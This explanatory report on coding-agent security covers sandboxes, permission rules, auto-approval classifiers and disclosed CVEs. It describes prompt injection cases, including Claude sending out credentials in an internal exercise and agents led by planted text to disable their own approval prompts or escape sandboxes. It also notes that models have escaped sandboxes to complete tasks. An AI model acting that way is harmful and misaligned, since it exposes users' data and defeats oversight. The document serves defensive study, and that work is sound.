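The harness may run this command without asking, because many users let sandboxed commands run automatically. The operating system then blocks the write, because Claude Code's sandbox makes the agent's settings files read-only, even inside the workspace. Otherwise, a command could edit them to give itself more permissions. The command fails, the harness adds the error to the model's prompt, and the permission prompts stay on.

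Users can't make an exception for one protected settings file without turning off all the sandbox's file limits, and a downloaded project's own settings can't turn those limits off. Codex similarly protects its settings folders and the folder where Git stores the project's history.

The agent might try to edit the settings with its file-editing tool instead of a command. In Claude Code, that tool works outside the sandbox, so the permission system has to block the edit, using its own list of protected files. The agent might also ask to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox. Depending on the mode, a person, a classifier or a stored rule decides whether to allow this. A stricter setting removes the option.

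The sandbox also does little to protect the project itself. The note could lead the agent to delete source files or write harmful code into the repair, and both actions stay within the workspace. The sandbox limits the repaired program while the agent tests it, but not when the developer later runs it from an ordinary command line.

### Attacks that look like the user's own request

In February 2026, Anthropic ran an internal exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt, using an email that looked like a colleague's request for help. Most of the prompt read like routine instructions, but one step had the agent read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Anthropic reran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent out the credentials 24 times.

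This was a direct prompt injection, because the instructions came from the user, who didn't know what they were asking the agent to do. Anthropic's model-level defences compare the agent's actions with what the user wants, and here the user appeared to have asked for the theft. Anthropic adds that a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same.

All 25 attempts used the same prompt, so the result shows how reliably that prompt worked, not how often such attacks succeed in general. It is still good evidence for Anthropic's narrower point that a defence based on the user's intentions can fail almost every time when the attacker's instructions arrive as the user's own.

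Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's environment would have protected the credentials, either a file limit that hides them or egress control that blocks the transfer whatever its purpose. Claude Code's default sandbox settings would have provided only part of this protection. Sandboxed commands can read credential files unless the user has denied access to them. Users are normally asked to approve connections to unfamiliar destinations, but an employee who believed the request came from a colleague might have approved the connection. A fixed list of allowed destinations doesn't depend on the employee's approval.

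Fixed limits can also fail if they allow too much. An outside researcher reported such a case in Claude Cowork. A malicious file in the workspace contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the workspace to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because it went to Anthropic's servers, which Cowork can't work without, and the proxy didn't check whose account would receive the data.

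Anthropic fixed this by adding a second proxy inside the virtual machine, which accepts requests to Anthropic's servers only if they carry the session's own credentials. The company now treats each domain on an allowlist as permission to use everything the domain offers, since an attacker could use any of it. In both cases, Anthropic writes, there was "nothing anomalous" for the model's defences to catch. It advises developers to limit the environment before working on the model's behaviour.

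Anthropic also found that established components held up better than its own code. The virtual machine software and seccomp were dependable, but the proxy Anthropic had written failed. This is a reason for other developers to build on the sandboxes that operating systems already provide, even when they don't fit the task perfectly.

### Files that programs outside the sandbox trust

*The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, a series from the security company Pillar Security (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), found that trusted programs outside a coding agent's sandbox may act on files the agent wrote inside it.

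Their main defensive lesson is to deny actions by default, as in Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, because an operating system has too many features for a sandbox's designers to list every dangerous action.

Designers should also protect any project settings that can start a program. Developers have long used such settings to build and test projects automatically, assuming that a person wrote and reviewed them. Cohen and colleagues recommend asking for explicit approval when an agent creates or changes one of these settings, and running any program the setting starts under the same limits as the agent. They also recommend that products track which files came from the user, the project and the agent. Claude Code follows part of this advice by protecting editor settings and shell startup files as well as the agent's own settings. But the rest of the folder is writable,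 so Anthropic has to keep the list of protected files up to date.

The third lesson is to restrict the agent's access to services already running on the computer. A service with broad rights can do things for the agent that the sandbox forbids it to do itself, much like the compiler in Hardy's story. Anthropic warns users of a similar risk with sockets, and Codex blocks them by default when its network proxy is on.

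Pillar says the flaws it reported in Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and Cursor (a code editor with a built-in agent) have been fixed. OpenAI paid a bounty for one that it rated as high severity. Google accepted two findings in Antigravity, its other coding tool, as valid but lowered their severity, arguing that an attacker would have to deceive the user or get them to trust a malicious project. Google did not patch them, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*. Google's reasoning is less reassuring for coding agents than for most software, because developers routinely open strangers' projects. Pillar sells software that monitors this kind of activity, so it has a commercial interest in the findings, but the vendors' fixes confirm that the problem was real.

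### The device's own protections

The device's protections still apply when an agent's sandbox is off or has a flaw. The simplest is to run the agent without administrator rights, which normally keeps its commands from changing settings for the whole machine. Codex keeps the setup steps that need administrator rights in a separate program, so the harness itself can run with ordinary rights.

Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program included with Windows, has a feature called tamper protection that stops other programs, even those with administrator rights, from disabling its real-time scanning and other core functions. On a home computer, the owner can still turn these functions off by hand in the Windows Security app. Tamper protection covers the antivirus program, not the agent, so it would not have stopped the note in the test-repair example. Microsoft also advertises Defender as protecting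 against prompt injection in real time, but its announcement gives no figures for how many attacks Defender catches.

Microsoft gives some agents their own standard Windows accounts, separate from the user's, so Windows can apply permissions to an agent without changing the user's own. *Securing AI agents on Windows* (Microsoft, 2025) announced this for Copilot Actions, an agent that works with apps and files on the user's behalf.

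Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes a preview in which an agent worked in its own Windows session with its own desktop. The feature was off by default, and only an administrator could turn it on, which enabled it for everyone on the device. The agent had limited access to the user's profile but could request access to six common folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In later preview builds, users could set each agent's access to those folders to always, never or only after asking.

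Separate accounts reduce ambient authority because the agent no longer has all of the user's rights. They also let Windows log whether the person or the agent took an action. But the six folders hold many people's most important documents, and an agent with access to them can read and change all of their contents. It can also open any folder shared by all users of the computer. A separate account therefore protects the user's settings and stored keys better than their documents.

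Microsoft Execution Containers give agents from other companies a similar separation. In one form, the agent runs under its own account and session, away from the user's desktop and clipboard. A lighter form, intended for coding agents, keeps the agent in the user's environment but limits which files and network domains it can access. Microsoft also plans to offer small virtual machines for riskier work, and cites research showing that language models are getting better at escaping sandboxes. Anthropic has seen its own models escape a sandbox just to complete a task.

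An organisation can set these limits centrally, so that neither an employee nor a hijacked agent can loosen them. Anthropic lets administrators require the Claude Code sandbox, prevent the program from starting without it, and stop the agent from retrying failed commands outside it. Employees can still add to settings that are lists, such as the folders a command may read, unless the administrator locks them. Containers are harder to enforce because Claude Code doesn't require them. A company can supply one with every project, but it needs other tools to stop people from running the agent elsewhere.

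Companies can set similar central requirements for Codex and deliver them from the cloud, through Apple's device management or in a system file. OpenAI doesn't let its own staff use full-access mode. Its network policy allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. Microsoft has previewed policies that let companies manage agent accounts on Windows with the tools they already use to manage their computers. These policies include more permissive options for groups such as developers.

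### What containment costs

Once a sandbox is working, it can save users time. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, because users no longer have to approve commands that can't do much harm. Fewer prompts may also improve security, since people pay less attention to each request when there are many.

Sandboxes can be difficult to set up. On Windows, Codex's stronger design needs an administrator to approve new user accounts and firewall rules, and many companies forbid one or both on their laptops. Claude Code's sandbox doesn't run natively on Windows, so Windows users have to install a Linux environment or use a container or virtual machine. On recent versions of Ubuntu, a popular form of Linux, the default security policy stops Bubblewrap from working until an administrator adds an exception.

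Sandboxes also break ordinary tools. Docker, which many developers use to run programs in containers, is incompatible with Claude Code's sandbox. Most database clients can't connect from inside it, even to a server the user has allowed, because they don't send their traffic through the proxy. Git can fail when it has to replace one of the protected files.

Virtual machines avoid some of these conflicts but take longer to start and are harder to monitor. Companies that evaluated Cowork asked why their endpoint security software couldn't monitor what Claude was doing. The isolation that contains Claude also blocks that software. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. A company may therefore have to choose between stronger isolation and better monitoring of the agent.

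When a tool fails in Claude Code's sandbox, the user can exclude it from the sandbox, and it then runs with the user's full access. A hijacked agent can then use that tool without the sandbox's limits. If the tool needs only one more folder or domain, Anthropic advises allowing that instead, which keeps the tool inside the sandbox.

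## How permission rules and automatic approval decide what runs

Permission rules determine whether the harness runs a command at all, and a sandbox limits what the command can reach while it runs. The rules matter most when the sandbox is off or the user has excluded a tool from it.

### Prompts and stored rules

In Claude Code's Manual mode, the harness asks the user before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or use the network. For a shell command, the permission prompt shows the command and a short description of its purpose. The user can refuse the command, approve it once, or approve it and skip the prompt for similar commands in future. Some prompts also include an option to switch to auto mode, in which a classifier makes these decisions instead of the user.

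If the user chooses to skip future prompts for a shell command, Claude Code usually saves an allow rule that applies to every later session in the same project. Approval to edit files lasts only until the current session ends. When the user approves a shell command this way, they have seen only that command, but the saved rule may cover many others that the agent hasn't written yet.

Users can also write their own rules. A deny rule blocks an action, an ask rule requires the user's approval, and an allow rule lets the action run. Claude Code checks them in that order and applies the first match, so a narrow allow rule can't make an exception to a broad deny rule. According to Anthropic, the harness enforces these rules, so a planted note might lead the model to attempt a forbidden action but doesn't change what the harness allows.

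Rules for shell commands work by comparing text. Claude Code splits a chain of commands into its parts and checks each one, so a rule that allows one command doesn't also allow the others chained to it. But an agent can often start a blocked program with a command that the deny rule doesn't match, so Anthropic warns that a deny rule is not a security boundary around a program.

File rules have a similar gap. The University of Vermont points out that a control on Claude Code's built-in file tools doesn't automatically cover its shell commands. A rule that denies access to a file stops the built-in tools and some common commands that name the file, but stopping a script that opens the file itself takes a sandbox.

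### Why a rule for a programming language allows any code

An interpreter is a program that runs code written in a language such as Python. Suppose a user gets tired of approving small Python scripts and allows every command that begins with "python". The harness then checks only that first word, so the rest of the command can give the interpreter any Python program. That program can delete files, open network connections and start other programs, including ones the user has denied by name. The rule therefore permits as much as one that allows every shell command.

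A rule that lets the agent run any of a project's scripts has much the same effect, because the project's files determine what those scripts do, and a stranger may have written those files.

Such rules are common. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had created an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026, with 5% allowing any command and another 43% allowing an interpreter. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026), Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues report that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python".

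Codex's rules can also let matching commands run outside the sandbox, so a broad rule can remove that protection from many commands. OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises users to allow a specific task, such as running a project's tests, instead of any code in a given programming language.

### Modes with fewer prompts or none

A permission mode sets what happens to actions that no rule covers. The table summarises Claude Code's modes as Anthropic described them in late November 2026.

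| Mode | What runs without asking | What happens to other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files in the workspace | The user decides |
| Accept edits | Reading, editing and simple file commands in the workspace | The user decides |
| Plan | Reading and exploring | The classifier or the user reviews commands, and edits wait until the user approves a plan |
| Auto | Reading files and most edits in the workspace | The classifier decides |
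| Don't ask | Reading files in the workspace | The harness refuses them |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything | A few still need approval, such as deleting the home folder |

Deny rules apply in every mode, including bypass mode, which otherwise removes nearly all of the harness's checks, even those on changes to the agent's own settings. In bypass mode, the agent can also retry a command outside the sandbox without asking, unless the user has turned such retries off. Anthropic warns that this mode offers no protection against prompt injection and tells users to run it only in isolated environments such as containers or virtual machines. However, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 25% of interactive sessions started in this mode.

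Claude Code ignores a project's own settings file if that file sets sessions to start in auto or bypass mode, so opening a stranger's project isn't enough to remove the permission prompts.

Codex has separate settings for its approval policy and its sandbox mode. A user can have it ask before running any command outside a trusted set, ask only when it needs to go beyond the sandbox, or never ask. An agent that never asks can still run inside a sandbox, but what OpenAI calls "full access" combines never asking with no sandbox.

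### Claude Code's auto mode, step by step

Anthropic built Claude Code's auto mode for people who would otherwise skip every permission prompt. Claude Code handles most actions in two earlier steps, so they never reach auto mode's classifier.

In Claude Code's auto mode, the harness first checks each action against a fixed set of safe actions and the user's rules. Tools that can't change anything, such as those that read files or search text, run immediately. Deny rules still block commands, ask rules still prompt the user, and narrow allow rules still let commands through. But Claude Code suspends broad allow rules, such as those covering all shell commands or a whole interpreter, until the user leaves auto mode. Anthropic explains that if these rules stayed in force, "the commands most capable of causing damage" would never reach the classifier. It also says its list of broad rules will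 inevitably be incomplete.

Narrow rules can also let through more than the user intended, for example when a command includes an option the user hadn't considered. Anthropic offers a setting that suspends nearly all allow rules for shell commands in auto mode. The classifier then reviews those commands too, which slows the agent.

Edits inside the workspace come next, and most run without review. Anthropic reasons that developers can inspect and undo them with version control, which records each change to a project. But changes to protected files, such as Claude Code's own settings, normally go to the classifier, even if an allow rule covers them.

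The classifier handles most of what remains, including shell commands, web requests, calls to connected services and file changes outside the workspace. It works in two stages:

1. A quick check gives a one-word answer without any reasoning. Its instructions tell it to lean towards blocking, and if it finds no problem, the action runs.
2. If the quick check flags the action, the model considers the same information again and reasons through it before deciding.

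This saves time because most actions need only the quick check. The two stages also share almost all of their input, so the second can reuse most of the processing from the first. The second stage greatly reduces the number of harmless actions that auto mode blocks, but it lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage flagged.

The classifier's instructions tell it to judge an action by its effects. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier should assess what the script does, and it should treat a chain of commands as one action.

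It must also decide whether the user authorised the action. A request to "clean up" a project doesn't authorise the agent to erase its history, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question rather than an order. A user can override many of the block rules by naming the exact action and its target, but cannot override what Anthropic calls a hard deny rule. The built-in hard deny rule forbids sending private data to outsiders.

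Users can also set limits in conversation, such as by telling the agent not to publish anything yet. The classifier enforces a limit as long as it remains in the conversation. The limit can be lost in a long session, because Claude Code shortens old messages to save space. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything the agent must never do.

### What the classifier can and cannot see

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, apart from simple lookups such as file reads. Claude Code removes the agent's prose and tool results from this input.

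Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. An agent trying to delete something might write that the user had already approved the deletion, or that the files were its own. Without those explanations, the classifier has to compare the action with what the user wrote.

Removing tool results from the classifier's input is mainly a defence against prompt injection. Suppose a file tells the agent to send the user's passwords to an outside address, and the agent tries to do so. The classifier receives the attempted upload, which the user never requested, but not the file, so the file's text can't mislead it directly.

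The drawback is that the classifier often can't determine where a detail came from. If a user asks the agent to cancel a job and the agent names one, the classifier can't determine whether the name came from a search or the agent made it up. It also doesn't receive the result of a check on whether a project is public. Anthropic has since filled some of these gaps by giving the classifier selected facts. For example, before running a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code looks for such work and passes what it finds to the classifier.

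Anthropic compared this design with two others. When the classifier also received the agent's prose and tool results, it did worse on a set of real actions that went beyond what users wanted. When it received only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

The classifier does read one kind of project text, a file of standing instructions for the agent called CLAUDE.md, so that a rule written there guides both the agent and the classifier. People who open a stranger's project should therefore read that file first. The classifier ignores any rules for itself in the project's settings files, because a downloaded project could otherwise include rules that approve the actions it prompts.

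Anthropic's documentation describes these restrictions for requests that Claude Code itself sends to the classifier. In many sessions, Anthropic's servers now review actions as part of ordinary requests to the model. If the server reviews a session but returns no decision on an action, Claude Code blocks the action, following the principle of fail-safe defaults.

### Incoming content, subagents and repeated blocks

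The agent still reads all the content that the classifier doesn't, so a separate scanner on Anthropic's servers checks tool results before the agent receives them. If a result looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the scanner adds a warning that the agent should treat the content with suspicion and return to the user's request. The suspicious text stays in the prompt, so the agent can still follow it.

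Anthropic argues that the scanner and the classifier are much harder to defeat together than separately. Planted text has to escape the scanner, mislead the agent, and lead to an action that the classifier classifies as both safe and wanted. Multiplying the two checks' failure rates is more justified here than it would be for two models reading the same text, because the classifier doesn't read the text that misled the agent. The checks still aren't fully independent, since a hijacked agent writes the tool calls that the classifier evaluates.

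Neither check is well suited to stopping attacks like the one in Anthropic's February exercise, where the attacker's instructions arrived as the user's own request. The hard deny rule against sending private data out is more useful against such attacks because it applies whatever the user asks for, but it only works if the classifier detects the transfer.

Agents often give part of a job to a subagent, another agent that works on it separately. The subagent receives the main agent's instructions in place of the user's message, so anything the main agent asks for can look authorised. The classifier therefore compares the assignment with the user's request before the subagent starts, while that request is still available. It then reviews the subagent's actions under the usual rules.

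When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews its work again, in case something the subagent read hijacked it. If this review finds a problem, Claude Code adds a warning to the subagent's report but still delivers it.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent normally receives a reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three consecutive blocks or twenty in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the next action. Users can't change the block limits.

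The limits reduce how many attempts a hijacked agent can make in one session before a person finds out. They don't help if the first attempt succeeds, and an attacker whose text reaches many users gets a new set of attempts with each user.

Some sessions run without anyone present to answer a prompt. In March 2026, Claude Code ended such a session when the session reached a limit. By late November, it instead refused the action and let the agent keep working. This makes these sessions more reliable but gives a hijacked agent more chances to do harm.

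### The block rules

Anthropic sorts the default block rules into four groups:

- **Destroying or leaking data.** The agent may not delete cloud storage in bulk, erase a project's history or send internal data to outsiders.
- **Weakening security.** It may not make the system harder to monitor or defend.
- **Crossing trust boundaries.** It may not run code copied from outside projects, search stored passwords for ones that work, or send data to a service the user never named.
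- **Bypassing review or affecting other people.** It may not skip the safeguards on shared systems, or change jobs and resources that it didn't create.

One of the three main examples in the group on weakening security is disabling logs, which does no visible damage but removes the record someone would need to discover an attack or work out what happened. Turning off antivirus software would also count as weakening security, because it makes the computer harder to defend.

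A manipulated agent could also give an attacker lasting access to the computer. Adding an SSH key may let the attacker log in after the agent has stopped, and a scheduled job can restart a program every day. Closing the agent removes neither, so the user would have to find and delete them.

The last is changing the agent's own permission settings. The classifier needs to block the change itself, because the loosened rules may let a later harmful action through.

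By late November 2026, the default rules listed many more ways to weaken security. They blocked the agent from running commands with options that disable a safety guard, and from starting another agent with neither human approval nor a sandbox. They also blocked it from operating Claude Code's interface, which the classifier treats as an attempt to change the agent's permissions.

Another rule bars the agent from deleting tests of security features, such as passwords and access control, or forcing those tests to pass. This matters for any request to fix failing tests, because deleting a test is an easy way to make the failure disappear.

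### The test repair in auto mode

Suppose the developer in the test-repair example is using auto mode, and the agent first tries to run the tests. If the developer has a narrow allow rule for that command, it runs immediately. Otherwise, the command goes to the classifier, which should approve it because fixing tests normally requires running them.

The agent then opens the stranger's note. Reading a file always counts as safe, so the classifier doesn't review this step. The scanner checks the note's contents and may add a warning. The model may then ignore the note and continue the repair.

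If the model follows the note, it proposes an edit to Claude Code's settings file that would turn off the permission prompts. Most edits inside the workspace run without review, but this file is protected, so the edit goes to the classifier. The classifier receives the developer's request, the earlier tool calls and the proposed edit, but not the note. A request to fix tests does not authorise a change to the agent's permissions, so the quick check should flag the edit, and the second stage should confirm the block under the rule against weakening security.

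Claude Code then refuses the edit and tells the agent why. The agent can return to the tests. If the agent's next two actions that go to the classifier are also attempts to change the settings, Claude Code involves the developer again after the third block.

If the agent had had a subagent read the project, the same rules would have applied to the subagent's edit. The final review could also have warned the main agent if the subagent's report repeated the note's instructions.

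In Manual mode, the developer would have seen the edit straight away but could have approved it by mistake. In bypass mode, Claude Code would have made the change unless a deny rule covered it. In auto mode, a classifier decides, and it can make mistakes too.

### Codex's Auto-review

Codex's equivalent, Auto-review, covers a narrower set of decisions. The agent works inside its sandbox without review, and a second agent reviews its requests to go beyond the sandbox, along with certain calls to connected services and visits to new websites. OpenAI calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because it changes who answers a request but leaves the sandbox's limits unchanged.

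Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the division of work between the sandbox and the reviewer with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The other 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused 7. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. These figures don't measure whether the reviewer's decisions were right.

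The reviewer can block attempts to search for passwords, send private data to untrusted places, destroy important data, or weaken security broadly or for a long time. It also takes the user's wishes into account, and OpenAI says that in its own deployment the reviewer can approve even a high-risk action if the user has given enough authorisation.

Auto-review's reviewer receives more information than Claude Code's classifier does. It gets relevant tool results and the messages the agent has shown the user, but not the agent's hidden reasoning, and it can occasionally look up missing facts. It may therefore be able to trace where a file name or address came from. But planted text can also reach the reviewer, so the same text might mislead both it and the agent. OpenAI accepts that risk to give the reviewer more context, while Anthropic withholds some context from its classifier to keep hostile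 text out.

In the test-repair example, Codex's sandbox would block a command that tried to change its protected settings. The agent would have to request permission to leave the sandbox, and the reviewer would compare that request with the developer's instructions and perhaps with the note. If the note led the agent to run harmful code that stayed inside the sandbox, Auto-review would never examine that code.

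Codex interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row, or after ten in the last fifty reviews of the same turn. A turn is the work that follows one user message. A user can approve one more attempt at a refused action, but the reviewer considers it again and may still refuse.

In some cases, OpenAI's testers could mislead the reviewer into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues say they are working on fixes but don't expect such systems to provide firm guarantees. In May 2026, OpenAI's documentation still listed the user as the default reviewer. A later release added a simple option to turn on Auto-review when Codex starts.

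### From research preview to default

Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview for Team plan customers. *Auto mode for Claude Code* presented it as a safer alternative to skipping all prompts, but still recommended using it in isolated environments. In an engineering article dated 25 March, Anthropic said that people who carefully checked every action might be worse off with auto mode.

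Five months later, auto mode became the default for many of those people too. Anthropic announced the change on 7 August, and Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* that it took effect on 14 August. New sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. Enterprise customers, and people who used Claude through its programming interface or another company's cloud, still had to turn it on.

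Anthropic defended the new default by arguing that most users approve nearly every permission prompt, and that auto mode did at least as well as manual review in all its tests. It still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

On 22 October, Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. By late November, it was also the default for interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and Visual Studio Code on every plan, with exceptions such as organisations using Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law.

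In March, Anthropic blocked the agent from sending changes directly to a project's main branch, the shared version that other developers build on. By late November, Anthropic allowed this by default in the project the agent was working on, although the classifier still checked the changes for secrets and other dangers. Teams that want a person to approve these changes can add an ask rule, which forces a prompt even in auto mode.

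## Reported vulnerabilities in agent software

Permission rules and sandboxes are software, so they can have bugs. A bug can let an action bypass a check and run when the harness should have refused it or asked first. When someone finds such a flaw, the vendor normally fixes it and publishes an advisory naming the affected versions. Many of these flaws also get a number in the CVE list, a public catalogue of security flaws run by the American non-profit MITRE, and a CVSS severity score from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 count as high, and scores of 9.0 or more as critical.

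### Agents that could change their own settings

GitHub Copilot is a coding assistant from GitHub, which Microsoft owns. On 12 August 2025, Microsoft published CVE-2025-53773, a flaw in Copilot and Visual Studio that let an attacker run code on the user's machine. MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773* classes it as command injection. Cyber Security News' *GitHub Copilot RCE Vulnerability* traces it to Copilot's ability to change a project's settings file. Because Copilot could change its approval setting without asking the user, planted text could lead it to turn off approval prompts and then run the attacker's commands.

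Microsoft scored the flaw 7.8 and released a fix. According to STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio* (2025), Microsoft also rated it "Important", listed it as not exploited, and judged exploitation less likely.

A week earlier, a similar flaw in Cursor had become public as CVE-2025-54135. Cursor let its agent write most files in the workspace without approval. It required approval to edit certain sensitive settings files, but not to create them if they didn't exist, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-54135* (2025). Planted text could get the agent to create a missing settings file, such as the one that lists the services Cursor connects to. An entry in that file can make Cursor start a program, so the attacker's code could run without the user's approval. SecurityWeek credits the discovery to the research group Aim Labs. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 1.3.9.

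Sources give different severity scores for the Cursor flaw. SecurityWeek gives 8.6, while Intruder's *CVE-2025-54135* (2025) lists both 8.5 and 9.8. The 8.5 follows from the rating details in CVEfeed's *CVE-2025-54135*, which list the attack as difficult and requiring limited prior access. A score of 9.8 means an easy attack that needs no prior access. Neither score fits prompt injection very well. The attacker needs no account on the victim's machine, which favours the higher score, but the attack works only if the model follows the planted text, and CVSS has no field for how likely that is.

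Kiro is a code editor with a built-in agent from Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS reported in *CVE-2026-10591* (2026) that Kiro's file-writing tool did not sufficiently restrict access to files that can cause code to run. Planted instructions could lead the agent to write to one of these files, and the attacker's commands would run when someone opened the folder. AWS fixed the flaw in version 0.11 and offered no workaround for older versions.

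Tenable's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026) scores the Kiro flaw 8.8 under version 3 of CVSS, and Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026) scores it 8.6 under version 4. The 8.8 is one point higher than Copilot's score under the same version, although the two flaws are much alike. The whole difference comes from the field that records whether an attack is local or remote. Microsoft classed its flaw as local because the harmful code runs on the user's own machine, while the Kiro rating classes the attack as remote because the attacker can be anywhere. Either reading is defensible, so a one-point gap between two agents may not help a buyer judge which is safer.

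Accounts also differ on who found the Kiro flaw. Hyrax's *August 2026* (2026) dates the disclosure to 22 July 2026 and credits two security companies, Intezer and Kodem Security. AWS's bulletin, published on 2 June 2026, is the more reliable source. In the text as it stood on 23 June, AWS thanks Cymulate, another security company, for reporting the flaw privately and working with AWS on it. Intezer and Kodem may have published their own work in July, but by then the fix had been public for seven weeks.

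AWS doesn't say when Cymulate reported the flaw, though it must have been before the bulletin. Lutra Security's copy of the CVE record shows that Amazon reserved the number on 1 June, but a vendor can do that long after it first hears of a flaw.

### Why writing a settings file can grant permission

In all three cases, the agent only wrote text to a file, usually in a folder where it was allowed to write. Asking the user to approve every such edit would make a coding agent tiresome to use, and most edits don't need approval. But the harness treats a settings file as a record of the user's decisions, even though it can't distinguish lines the user wrote from lines the agent wrote.

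In the Copilot flaw, the harness makes the mistake of treating the agent's change to the settings as an ordinary edit. After that, the harness is following its own rules when it runs the attacker's command without asking. Someone who examined only the harmful command would find that the stored settings allowed it.

The Cursor and Kiro flaws bypass the permission system in a different way. The agent writes a file that causes the editor itself to start a program, so the harness never receives a tool call for that program. The attacker's program can therefore run on the user's machine even if the user approved every command the agent asked to run. With Kiro, that could happen the next time someone opened the folder, perhaps days after the agent had reported success.

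A harness can have separate rules for writing files and running commands, but if the agent can freely write to a file that determines what runs, its permission to write also lets it run commands. Hardy's compiler had the same problem, because its permission to write in a folder also let it overwrite the billing file there.

The remedy is to ask the user before any change to these files, as Cohen and colleagues recommend for settings that can start a program. Cursor had a rule that protected existing settings files, but many projects have no such file, so the rule left them unprotected. The rule has to apply to the file's name and location, whether or not the file exists yet.

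Knowing which files to include is harder, because a fixed list can miss some, as it can in a sandbox. AWS describes the Kiro flaw as a lack of restrictions on a class of files and gives one file as an example, which is probably the right way to think about it.

### Acting on a project before the user trusts it

When someone first starts Claude Code in a folder, it asks whether they trust the files there. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), a bug in this startup dialog meant that versions before 1.0.111 could run code contained in a project before the user had accepted. The attack only required a user to start Claude Code in a folder containing the attacker's code.

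Anthropic disclosed the flaw on 3 October 2025. *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists severity scores of 8.7 and 8.8 under two versions of CVSS. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) reproduces Anthropic's thanks to an outside researcher who reported the flaw through HackerOne, a service that passes such reports to companies. Users with automatic updates received the fix automatically.

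The fix for this kind of flaw is to delay the dangerous step until the user has answered, and Anthropic has had to make it several times. On 19 November 2025, it disclosed a second flaw, described in GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025). Claude Code checked the installed version of Yarn, a tool that many projects use to manage code libraries. If the project contained certain Yarn settings, that check could run the project's code before the user had agreed to anything.

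Git caused a similar problem. A project's Git settings can name a program for Git to run, and agents call Git in the background at startup to check the project's state. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports that Claude Code 2.0.34, released on 5 November 2025, stopped making one such call before asking whether the user trusted the project. But the security company Manifold found the same startup behaviour in version 2.1.193, released in June 2026. Anthropic had fixed this again by version 2.1.196. When Manifold retested on 1 September, a later version of Claude Code was still vulnerable through a second path.

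These mistakes are easy to make because the startup steps look harmless. A programmer who adds a call to check a tool's version or the state of a project has no obvious reason to think it will run a stranger's code. Every such step has to come after the trust question, including steps that other programmers add years later. Fixing one step doesn't protect the others, and a later release can undo the fix, as the Git case shows.

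This type of flaw also occurs outside AI software. Visual Studio Code had one in 2021 and the JetBrains code editors had one in 2022, according to research by Sonar that The Hacker News cites. Manifold found eight such flaws in seven command-line agents and argued that the weakness lay in "the ordinary plumbing underneath", not in the model. At about the same time, OpenAI published three CVEs for the same type of flaw in Codex. In one of them, OpenAI confirmed that the attacker's program ran outside the sandbox and without a permission prompt. It had fixed the command-line version in release 0.131.0.

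The maintainers of goose, another of the seven agents, wrote that the attacker's command ran before the program had contacted a model. Even a model that perfectly resisted planted instructions would therefore not have prevented the attack. The maintainers' advisory gives the flaw a score of 7.0 and lists a fix in version 1.44.0.

The Git flaws are less alarming than they sound because they require the project to arrive with its Git settings intact, for example in a shared archive or on a USB stick. Most developers get a stranger's project with Git's ordinary download command, which doesn't copy those settings.

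### Plugin4Shell

People can extend an agent by installing plugins, which they usually find through a marketplace. A marketplace is a catalogue that lists where the agent can fetch each plugin. A plugin's owner can change its code at any time, so the version someone reviewed may not be the one users later install. Marketplaces address this by pinning, which means they record the identifier of the reviewed version and the agent is supposed to install only that version.

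On 17 September 2026, three researchers at AIR Security reported in *Plugin4Shell* that four of the best-known agents, Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI, requested the pinned version of a plugin but never verified that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository, where its code is stored online, could substitute other code while the agent still showed the reviewed version as installed. The substitute would run with the user's rights, as plugins do by default. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, describes the fix as a single line that compares the installed code with the pinned version and stops if they differ.

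The attack requires control of the plugin's repository. The plugin's author could turn malicious, or an attacker could steal the author's account or take over a repository that has changed owners. The researchers call the flaw "zero-click", meaning the victim doesn't have to do anything. Sakis (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, adds that this applies where automatic updates are on. Without them, the user would have to install or update the plugin first.

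The four vendors responded very differently. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) gives the timeline:

- **May and June.** AIR Security found the flaw and told all four vendors. Anthropic fixed it in Claude Code 2.1.179, released on 16 June.
- **August.** Google confirmed that it would not fix Gemini CLI, which it is retiring. AIR Security verified OpenAI's fix in Codex 0.146.0.
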